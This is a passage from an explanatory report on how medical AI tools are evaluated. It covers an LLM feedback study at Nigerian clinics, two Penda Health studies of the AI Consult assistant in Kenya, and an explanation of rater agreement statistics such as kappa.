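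Google has also tried a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE with 100 patients before urgent care appointments. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, but the study had no comparison group. A larger trial may include one. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomized study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

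None of these studies repeats the Oxford experiment with a current chatbot, comparing the decisions of people who use it with those of people who use their usual sources. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios, answers and code, which another team could reuse to run the experiment again. The scenarios may be in the training data of newer models, which would make the scores of models tested alone hard to interpret. This would matter less for the results of people using the models, because they would still have to describe the symptoms and decide whether to call an ambulance.

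## Care plans in Nigeria judged with and without seeing the patient

The Oxford researchers could set the right answers in advance because they had invented the patients. With real patients, testers have to decide whose judgment to trust. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used three standards at two clinics in Nigeria: physicians who had examined the patients, laboratory tests, and academic physicians who only read the notes. The academic physicians thought a language model's advice had improved the care plans, but the other two standards showed little or no overall improvement.

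### Two plans for every patient

The two private clinics are in the city of Kano, and the study ran there from January to May 2025. The model's intended users were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are sometimes the main provider in rural areas. Each visit had five steps:

1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and advice.
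2. The model read the worker's notes and sent back feedback, and the worker could revise the plan.
3. An on-site physician examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection (UTI) and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
5. The physician looked at the results, then rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one came after the feedback.

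Nobody carried out the workers' plans, so bad advice from the model couldn't hurt anyone. The unassisted plan also gave the study a baseline for every patient.

One published sample of feedback concerns a woman with leg pain and a blood pressure of 163/107. The worker had planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model advised measuring her blood pressure again, treating it first if it was still high, and checking the joint for swelling.

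The model was a September 2024 version of o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, according to the trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025).

In response to the feedback, the workers changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. They reported an error in only 0.5% of visits, but they had to write an explanation to report one. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

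### What the on-site physicians thought

The study covered 660 visits, but because of a software fault, physicians in the first weeks always saw the unassisted plan first. The researchers discarded those ratings, which left 491 visits, and have ratings for 450 of them. A month-long server failure, mentioned in the study's *Replication Package* (Abaluck, 2025), may explain the missing 41.

In the later visits, when the plans were shown in random order, physicians found errors about 2.7 percentage points more often in whichever plan they read first. That is three times the estimated effect of the feedback, so keeping the early ratings would have made the model look better than it was.

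The table shows the physicians' ratings. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Physicians' judgment | Unassisted plans | Change with feedback, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 | −4.0 to +2.2 |
| Short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 | −5.1 to +1.5 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.1 |
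| Severe loss of healthy life | 2.9% | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.1 |

The first row is good evidence that the feedback left most flawed plans flawed. Almost two thirds of the unassisted plans contained an error, and the feedback is unlikely to have lowered that share by more than about four points. The last two rows are much weaker evidence about the rare errors that do the most harm. They are compatible with no benefit, but also with the feedback preventing a fifth of the long-term risks or two thirds of the severe losses.

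Physicians rated severity on a scale of healthy time lost, with worked examples. For an adult, an unnecessary antibiotic counts as 2.5 hours lost, untreated malaria as nine weeks, and the wrong antibiotics for septic shock as 23 years. The average estimated loss from an unassisted plan was 1,018 hours, or about six weeks. With feedback, the average was 147 hours lower, but the confidence interval is wide, from 840 hours lower to 545 hours higher, because a few extreme cases can dominate the average.

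Some parts of the plans did improve. The share that lacked a necessary medication fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, and the share that lacked necessary care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41.1%. But tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, and the share of plans with a missing diagnosis stayed at about 43%.

The blinding was imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time. They tended to rate a plan more favourably if they thought the model had helped with it, so the imperfect blinding probably didn't hide a benefit.

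A more serious problem is that physicians judged each plan against their own diagnosis, so they might have marked a model's suggestion as an error when it was better than their own. In the analysis plan filed with the registry entry, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the on-site physicians know the patients best but can also make mistakes.

### What the laboratory tests showed

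The table compares the tests each plan requested with the patients' laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. Patients without relevant symptoms count as negative even if nobody tested them.

| | Malaria | UTI | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Positive | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tests in unassisted plans (positive) | 313 (13) | 27 (2) | 41 (4) |
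| Tests in assisted plans (positive) | 290 (12) | 41 (3) | 65 (5) |
| Tests in physicians' plans (positive) | 138 (9) | 14 (3) | 20 (4) |

The feedback led workers to request 23 fewer malaria tests overall, 22 of which would have been negative. The other was for a patient who had malaria. The model's feedback was to start treatment only after a positive test, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

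For anaemia, workers added 24 tests and found one more case. About 11% of patients in the anaemia column were positive, so testing 24 of them at random would have found two or three. For UTI, 14 extra tests also found one more case. The tests cost only about 50 cents each, so the extra tests may still be worthwhile, but the model didn't seem to direct them to the right patients.

The researchers also checked whether patients with each condition would have received the right drug and patients without it would have avoided unnecessary treatment. The plans got this wrong in 7.4% of cases without feedback. Feedback lowered that rate by 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

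There was little room to improve malaria testing, since the study took place in the dry season and the unassisted plans already requested tests for 13 of the 15 positive patients. There was much more room to improve on anaemia, since even the assisted plans missed 44 of 49 cases. The physicians' initial plans missed 45, which is another reason not to assume those plans were correct. However, the physicians had the test results by the time they rated the workers.

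### Why so many changes did so little good

Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the model's recommendations by whether following them would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plans closer together, 35% would have moved them further apart, and the rest had no clear effect.

Workers were supposed to filter out the bad advice, but they followed about 37% of the recommendations that would bring the plans closer together and 34% of those that would move them further apart. Their satisfaction with the feedback was therefore a poor guide to its quality.

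Missing information explains a small part of the problem. The researchers took each worker's plan, replaced the worker's description of the patient with the physician's, and asked the model for new feedback. Its recommendations on laboratory tests improved, but those on prescriptions hardly changed. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

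### The same 59 patients, seen and unseen

The third standard was a panel of three academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them reviewed each of 59 patient cases. They read the worker's two notes in random order, along with the on-site physician's notes and the test results, but never met the patient.

The researchers chose patients if the on-site physician had rated their unassisted plan as very harmful, or if their two plans had received very different ratings. The table compares how the two groups of physicians judged these patients' plans.

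| | Academic: unassisted plans | Academic: change with feedback | On-site: unassisted plans | On-site: change with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 | 93.2% | −3.6 |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 | 90.5% | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 | 47.1% | −6.5 |
| Less harmful of the two plans | 12.6% | +25.4 | 40.7% | −7.1 |

All four changes are statistically significant for the academic physicians, and none are for the on-site physicians. This difference in significance alone doesn't prove that the groups disagreed about the feedback. Their estimates for long-term harm are close, and the 12-point gap on errors is within its margin of uncertainty, which is roughly 13 points if the two sets of ratings are independent. The preferences in the last row are harder to reconcile, because the academic physicians clearly favoured the assisted plans while the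 on-site physicians leaned slightly the other way.

The groups also disagreed about individual patients. The kappa between an academic and an on-site physician was at most 0.06 for short-term harm, which is barely better than chance, and about 0.3 for long-term harm.

The researchers chose plans partly because on-site physicians had rated them harshly, which raises those physicians' error rate and probably explains some of the difference in the unassisted columns. Because of this selection, nobody knows whether the academic physicians would have seen an improvement across all 450 patients.

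### Why a note reader and a bedside physician can disagree

The researchers read the cases and traced the difference to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback seems to have led workers to do more about these patients' blood pressure, and the academic physicians expected this to improve patients' health more than the on-site physicians did.

Either group could be right. The academic physicians have more training and may better understand the long-term risks. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have concluded that treating blood pressure wouldn't work or wasn't what the patients had come for.

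To someone reading the notes of the woman with leg pain, ignoring a blood pressure of 163/107 is an obvious mistake, and a revised plan that deals with it is obviously better. The on-site physician might have measured her blood pressure again after a rest and found it normal, or learned that she had already given up two drugs because of the cost. These details are hypothetical, but the researchers told the model in its instructions that vital signs were hard to measure accurately at the clinic and that return visits were rare.

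The researchers also instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority and to address it only if there were signs of a severe heart condition. The model still put high blood pressure first in the sample feedback. Much of the credit the academic physicians gave the model may therefore have been for advice the researchers had asked it to leave out.

Notes also omit a lot of what happens in a consultation. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared recordings of 49 visits to US veterans' clinics with the clinicians' notes. Only 15 of the notes (31%) fully covered the medical issues patients had raised, and nearly half contained information the researchers couldn't verify from the recording. Yet the notes averaged 4.6 out of 5 for internal consistency and 4.5 for being easy to understand,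 so a clear and consistent note can still be a poor record of the visit.

The problem may be worse in poorer countries. According to *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, assessments based on medical records in these countries correlate poorly with those that use standardized patients, people trained to present a particular illness.

### What this means for tests graded from text

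HealthBench Professional and the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health both grade answers from text alone. This works well for invented patients, because the text contains everything there is to know about them, so the grader can judge whether the advice suits them. The description of a real patient can be wrong or incomplete, and the model and the grader may both miss the same facts. For example, if a health worker never asks about fever, neither the model nor the grader can tell that the patient has one.

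Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, used a text-based test in a similar setting. They collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and used a rubric to evaluate 524 question–answer pairs. Such a test can show whether models answer the workers' questions better than local clinicians do, but not whether the workers asked the right questions.

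The Nigerian results cast doubt on whether text-based grading is reliable even for comparing two answers, where any missing information affects both. Both plans came from the same consultation, but the on-site and academic physicians leaned towards different ones. The academic physicians also had the on-site physicians' notes, which most graders of text don't have.

Developers can still use text-based grading to catch advice that contradicts the notes, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. Raman and colleagues would call the idea that higher ratings mean better care an outcome assumption. To test it, developers could ask clinicians who saw the patients to rate a random sample of the same answers.

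Even that wouldn't settle the argument about blood pressure, and neither would short-term results, because the benefit of treatment might be preventing a stroke ten years later. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Kenyan trial, found better-rated notes but no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. Measuring the patients' blood pressure after six months would be more informative than another round of ratings.

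### Two clinics and an old model

Both clinics belong to the same private company and have more staff than typical public clinics in Nigeria. In a presentation of early results, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) add that the health workers were better trained than average and knew that nobody would carry out their plans. Less experienced workers might gain more from a second opinion but might also be worse at spotting bad advice. The patients were also often outside the workers' usual range, since in 77% of visits the worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician.

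In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That is a reasonable conclusion from the results for o1-mini, but the model was already behind the best ones when the study began and is far behind those of late 2026. A newer model would probably give better advice. The researchers could easily check this by giving it the 660 original notes and counting how many of its recommendations would bring the plans closer to the physicians'. They would need new visits to learn whether health workers would follow those recommendations.

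## A clinical assistant in Kenya, from expert ratings to patient outcomes

Nobody carried out the plans in the Nigerian study, so it couldn't show how a model's advice affects patients' health. Two studies at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, came closer to showing this because clinicians there treated real patients with the help of an assistant called AI Consult. In the first study, physicians who read the records found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. In the second, a randomized trial, physicians preferred the records made with the tool, but the trial did not show that patients did better.

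Two of Penda's leaders, Korom and Kiptinness, had endorsed the harder standard in 2022, when they wrote in *Primary care in Kenya* that the computer and the clinician together must produce a better outcome for the patient than the clinician alone. Both later took part in the two studies.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and then spent a year as a supervised intern. Clinical officers treat people of all ages, often with no specialist to ask.

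In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice. Use rose from 4% to 47% of consultations in eight months, according to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, which warns that overconfident clinicians will ask too rarely. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background. The second version works like this:

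1. The officer fills in part of the electronic record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to another field.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of each level of alert.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
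4. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can choose to read. A red alert pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.
5. The officer can change the entry, which triggers a new check, or leave it as it is.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She did and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

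Much of the development work went into the system around the model. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts to keep officers from ignoring them.

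### Fewer errors on the record

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the alerts, so the researchers could see what the tool would have flagged. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. (The paper gives 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579.)

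A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 of the records without knowing whether the officer had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main study period, from March onwards, and its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
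|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18) |

For every 14 patients an officer saw with the tool, about one avoided a treatment error. But half of the treatment plans still contained an error, partly because the tool missed many of them. The physicians found an error in 34% of the plans when the tool's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red.

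Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement doesn't explain the result, but a shared preference for fuller notes could explain part of it, since notes in the tool group were longer (about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study).

The improvement also depended on coaching. During the first month, officers with the tool left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as officers who couldn't see the alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then showed officers how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues' and appointed a champion at each clinic. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

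Patients' own reports were inconclusive. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients gave no answer. Some follow-up measures may also reflect satisfaction more than health. Patients who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medicine (12.3%), perhaps because many got the antibiotic they wanted.

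OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, concluded that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor" and that implementation matters more. A March 2026 opinion piece in Devex, *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, warned against celebrating the error figures before the evidence was complete, and the trial supplied part of the missing evidence.

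### The trial that followed patients

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. When the trial launched, PATH (2025), the non-profit that sponsored it, said the trial would examine whether the tool could prevent missed diagnoses and spare patients unnecessary repeat visits.

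The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither group knew which officers had the tool.

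This outcome reflects patients' health more directly than a rating of the notes, but it misses errors that cause no trouble within two weeks, such as overlooking high blood pressure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). In the raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). In the main analysis, which adjusts for clinic and clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference is not statistically significant.

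### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The most likely reason is that the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of those in the other group. Pipeline supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the other group. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to come back or report a problem, whether because they were sicker or lived closer, the tool group would have more failures even if the tool had no effect.

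A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse. In each clinic, the tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 16 of 400 (4%) | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |
| With the tool | 48 of 1,600 (3%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 51 of 2,000 (2.6%) |

The tool looks harmful in the last column only because most of its patients went to clinic A, where failures are common. The adjustment removes this distortion by, roughly, comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, so one officer with many failures doesn't dominate the result.

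The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect. But it depends on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures, fewer than two per officer. The paper's tables also don't give the number of failures at each clinic, which readers could use to check the explanation. The first study limited this problem by splitting officers within each clinic, but the trial paper doesn't describe doing so.

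The tool group had eight more treatment failures than the other group, but Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients had failures. The 23% is the statistical model's estimate of how much the odds of failure would fall if the two groups had comparable clinics and officers.

### What the interval leaves possible

Agweyu and colleagues convert the adjusted result to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The trial is therefore consistent with no benefit, and also with a benefit well worth the model's average running cost of four cents per patient.

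The interval makes a very large benefit unlikely. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, just outside the interval. They write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed. The plan was too optimistic in expecting a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13% to halve treatment failures.

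The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is much weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be. Each clinic had only about 12 failures on average, and the estimation method pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool "safe" in their abstract, which is also more than the trial could establish. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out almost double the odds of death or hospital admission in the tool group. In their discussion, the researchers warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

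### Better ratings in the same trial

The panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and clearly preferred the records from the tool group. The odds ratios were 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.68 for a comprehensive note and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan, all with intervals well above 1. An odds ratio of 1.71 means that if half of the treatment plans made without the tool reached a given rating, about 63% of those made with it would.

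The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them and mostly so in 42.4%, for a total of 91.8%. It rated another 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If a third of visits produced a red alert, as in the first study, about 1.4% of all visits would include unsafe or inappropriate advice in an alert that the officer had to acknowledge.

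Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts. The panel then judged whether each officer's response was justified:

| Officer's response to the alert | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In about 70% of all cases, the panel thought an officer who had followed the advice only partly or not at all was wrong to do so.

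These results leave three main explanations for why the records improved but the patients didn't measurably benefit, and more than one could be true.

### Did the ratings measure documentation?

AI Consult checks officers' notes, and an officer can often resolve its alerts by writing more. If an officer has already asked about vomiting but not recorded it, an alert will improve the note without changing the patient's care. In the first study, errors fell most in the history and examination, where writing more helps most. GPT-4.1, used as a grader, found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because a similar model had been checking the notes.

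The trial also counted specific decisions and found no improvement. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% without it. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 42% received the correct antibiotic treatment (including none, when none was needed) with the tool and 46% without. Neither difference is statistically significant. The antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients, too few to conclude much, but the blood pressure comparison covered more than 5,500 adults, so a large increase in detection is unlikely.

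Fuller notes can't explain all of the improvement, though. Treatment plans at Penda list the medicines patients will receive, and physicians in the first study found fewer wrong medicines in the tool group. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which is more than the model cost to run. Fuller notes alone wouldn't lower that spending, although this evidence is weaker because the researchers looked at spending only after seeing the main results.

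### Were failures too rare to show a benefit?

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

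A rough calculation shows how small the change could be. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all failures, and bad luck, poverty or forgotten tablets cause the rest. If the tool prevents 13% of treatment errors, as in the first study, failures fall by 6.5%, from 20 to about 18.7 per 1,000 patients. Detecting that difference would take roughly 350,000 patients if each patient's result were independent. It would take more in practice, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

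Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper's figure of more than 100,000 is for rare events such as hospitalization and death. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000, a trial planned on the original assumptions would need only about 36,000 patients, less than four times as many as this one had. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

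Because the outcome was rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but that isn't evidence that one exists. Patients' reports in the first study are a slight hint of a benefit, since they also favoured the tool by five per 1,000. That estimate was not significant either, and it came from the minority of patients who answered the phone.

### Did officers ignore good advice?

The panel judged that officers often had good advice on the screen and used only part of it. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. In the first study, coaching seems to have been necessary for much of the effect. Agweyu and colleagues regard the lack of incentives as a strength, because most clinics that buy such a tool won't coach their staff intensively. However, the trial doesn't show what the tool could achieve if officers cooperated fully.

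The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, because it saw only the records, which can leave out good reasons for ignoring an alert. Officers also complained that some alerts were wrong. One told Korom and colleagues that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers used the assistant's first version. It reports that officers changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of visits, and that they acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. That comparison probably exaggerates how readily officers accepted bad advice. When the researchers looked again at the harmful advice they had classed as major, much of it endorsed a mistake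 already in the officer's notes. An officer could follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually required a change.

Getting officers to follow more of the advice would help only if the advice addressed the reasons treatment fails. The improved ratings show that officers acted on at least some of it. If those changes really improved diagnoses and treatment plans, ignored alerts can't be the only reason the trial found no clear benefit. The Oxford study of chatbots found that good advice was similarly lost between the model and the public, but clinical officers are trained to judge what they read, and the software showed them the advice as they made decisions.

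Another possibility is that the comparison group had already learned from the tool. Its officers could have used the first version in 2024, and some had probably been in the tool group of the first study, which ended just before the trial. Korom and colleagues found that, over time, officers with the tool more often avoided triggering red alerts in the first place. Such learning would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the tool's benefit.

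### How the researchers and others read the result

Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering", because the tool improved clinical decisions but measurable benefits to patients were much harder to achieve. The paper concludes that any benefit is probably modest. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's high standards left the tool less to improve. This explanation is only partly convincing, because physicians in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

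Two outside experts drew different lessons. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University told Michigan Public that the study was important because it went beyond simulated tests. He was most excited about AI giving more people access to care, which the trial didn't measure. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, worried about grave errors and said that oversight "has to stay active" even for approved AI.

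A third of the treatment plans that passed the tool's check still had errors. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and the models of late 2026 would probably miss fewer problems. But a better model wouldn't make failures more common or get officers to follow its advice, so repeating the trial with one could easily end in the same uncertainty.

A trial could detect a benefit with fewer patients if it enrolled those at higher risk, such as feverish infants or adults with chest pain. If 10% of them had treatment failures without the tool, about 6,700 patients would be enough to detect a 25% relative reduction, keeping the original trial's other assumptions. The trial would provide little evidence about colds and sore throats, but it would cover the visits where a missed alert can do the most harm. During the first study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in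 which AI Consult had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen. Red alerts weren't reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

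## What the tests have in common and where they differ

The eight cases range from exam questions with an answer key to a trial that followed patients for two weeks. The table compares their designs.

| Case | Who wrote the cases | Who or what judged | Baseline | Real users | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Exam writers | A program with an answer key | None | No | Share of correct answers |
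| Banking scenarios | Bank specialists chose the uses, and a model drafted the scenarios | Nobody yet | None | No | Nothing yet |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | A model grader with physicians' rubrics | Physicians with unlimited time and web access | Only as authors of the conversations | Rubric points, adjusted for length |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Others in the same occupation | A professional's work on the same task | No | Share of comparisons won or tied |
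| ChatGPT Health | Doctors and researchers | A match with the urgency that three physicians chose | None | No | Share of answers with the right urgency |
| Oxford study | Doctors | A match with the doctors' answers | People with their usual sources | Members of the public, acting as patients | Conditions named and level of care chosen |
| Nigerian clinics | Nobody (real patients) | On-site physicians, laboratory tests, and physicians who read the notes | The same worker's plan before the feedback | Health workers, but nobody carried out their plans | Errors and likely harm in care plans |
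| Kenyan trial | Nobody (real patients) | Physicians who reviewed records and reported events | Clinical officers without the tool | Clinical officers treating patients | Quality of records, and treatment failure within 14 days |

In the last two rows, experts judged the results but didn't write the cases. Every result in the table depends on expert judgment, even if only in the answer key, so it matters how often experts agree.

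### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 chatbot replies and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable.

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Doctor A rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 88 replies, so their raw agreement is 88%. But each of them accepts 90% of the replies, and they would often agree even if they marked replies at random at that rate. Both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the doctors actually reach:

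kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

If each doctor had accepted 50 replies and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa therefore depends on both how often the doctors differ and how common bad replies are.

The two doctors agreed on 88% of the replies, but their kappa was only 0.33 because they mostly disagreed about which replies to reject. At least one doctor rejected 16 replies, and both rejected only four of them. The chatbot's failure rate is 4% if both doctors must reject a reply, 10% if only one doctor's vote counts, and 16% if either doctor's rejection is enough. Reporting only the 88% agreement would leave out this range.

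When almost every reply gets the same score, kappa can be nearly meaningless. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave the same clinical score to 108 of 110 chatbot replies (98.2%), but the weighted kappa was 0.491, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1. McHugh, who explains percent agreement and kappa for medical researchers, recommends reporting them together and would put little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60.

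Agreement between the physicians who rated records in the first Kenyan study was far below that limit, at 0.22 to 0.29. But the limit seems too strict for a study that averages thousands of blinded ratings. Random disagreement between raters makes a real difference between two groups harder to detect, but it doesn't tend to create one. Such disagreement is a much bigger problem when judging a single reply or counting rare, dangerous errors.

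### Clinicians' ratings of AI health advice

In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (October 2026), Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues had 15 clinicians rate 250 answers. Most were replies to recent health questions on Reddit, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or users with a "Physician" tag. The rest were health images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters from cancer specialists to family doctors. Three or four clinicians rated each answer on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and completeness. For each quality, they chose one of four levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "not applicable".

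Two clinicians chose the same option only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of task. When the researchers merged the four options into "agree" and "disagree", the figures rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly clinicians felt rather than whether they approved.

That is partly right, but merging options raises agreement even between two people choosing at random, from 20% with the original five options to 36% after the merger. With the merged options, in the worst case, about two in five pairs still differed on whether the answer had the quality or whether the quality applied. Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 on Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance, gives partial credit for near misses, and is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided ratings.

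The method may have added to the disagreement. Clinicians had to imagine an ideal answer and compare the real one with it, and eight of the 15 were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. Two doctors could notice the same omission and rate it differently because only one had expected the missing advice. All 15 were investigators on the study and had trained in Australia, so a more varied group might well agree less.

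Doctors also disagree about much narrower questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments from the original HealthBench, where physicians decided whether a reply met a single criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two judges and 77% of the judgments were positive, so chance agreement would be about 65%. Kappa would then be roughly 0.36, close to the value for the two imaginary doctors.

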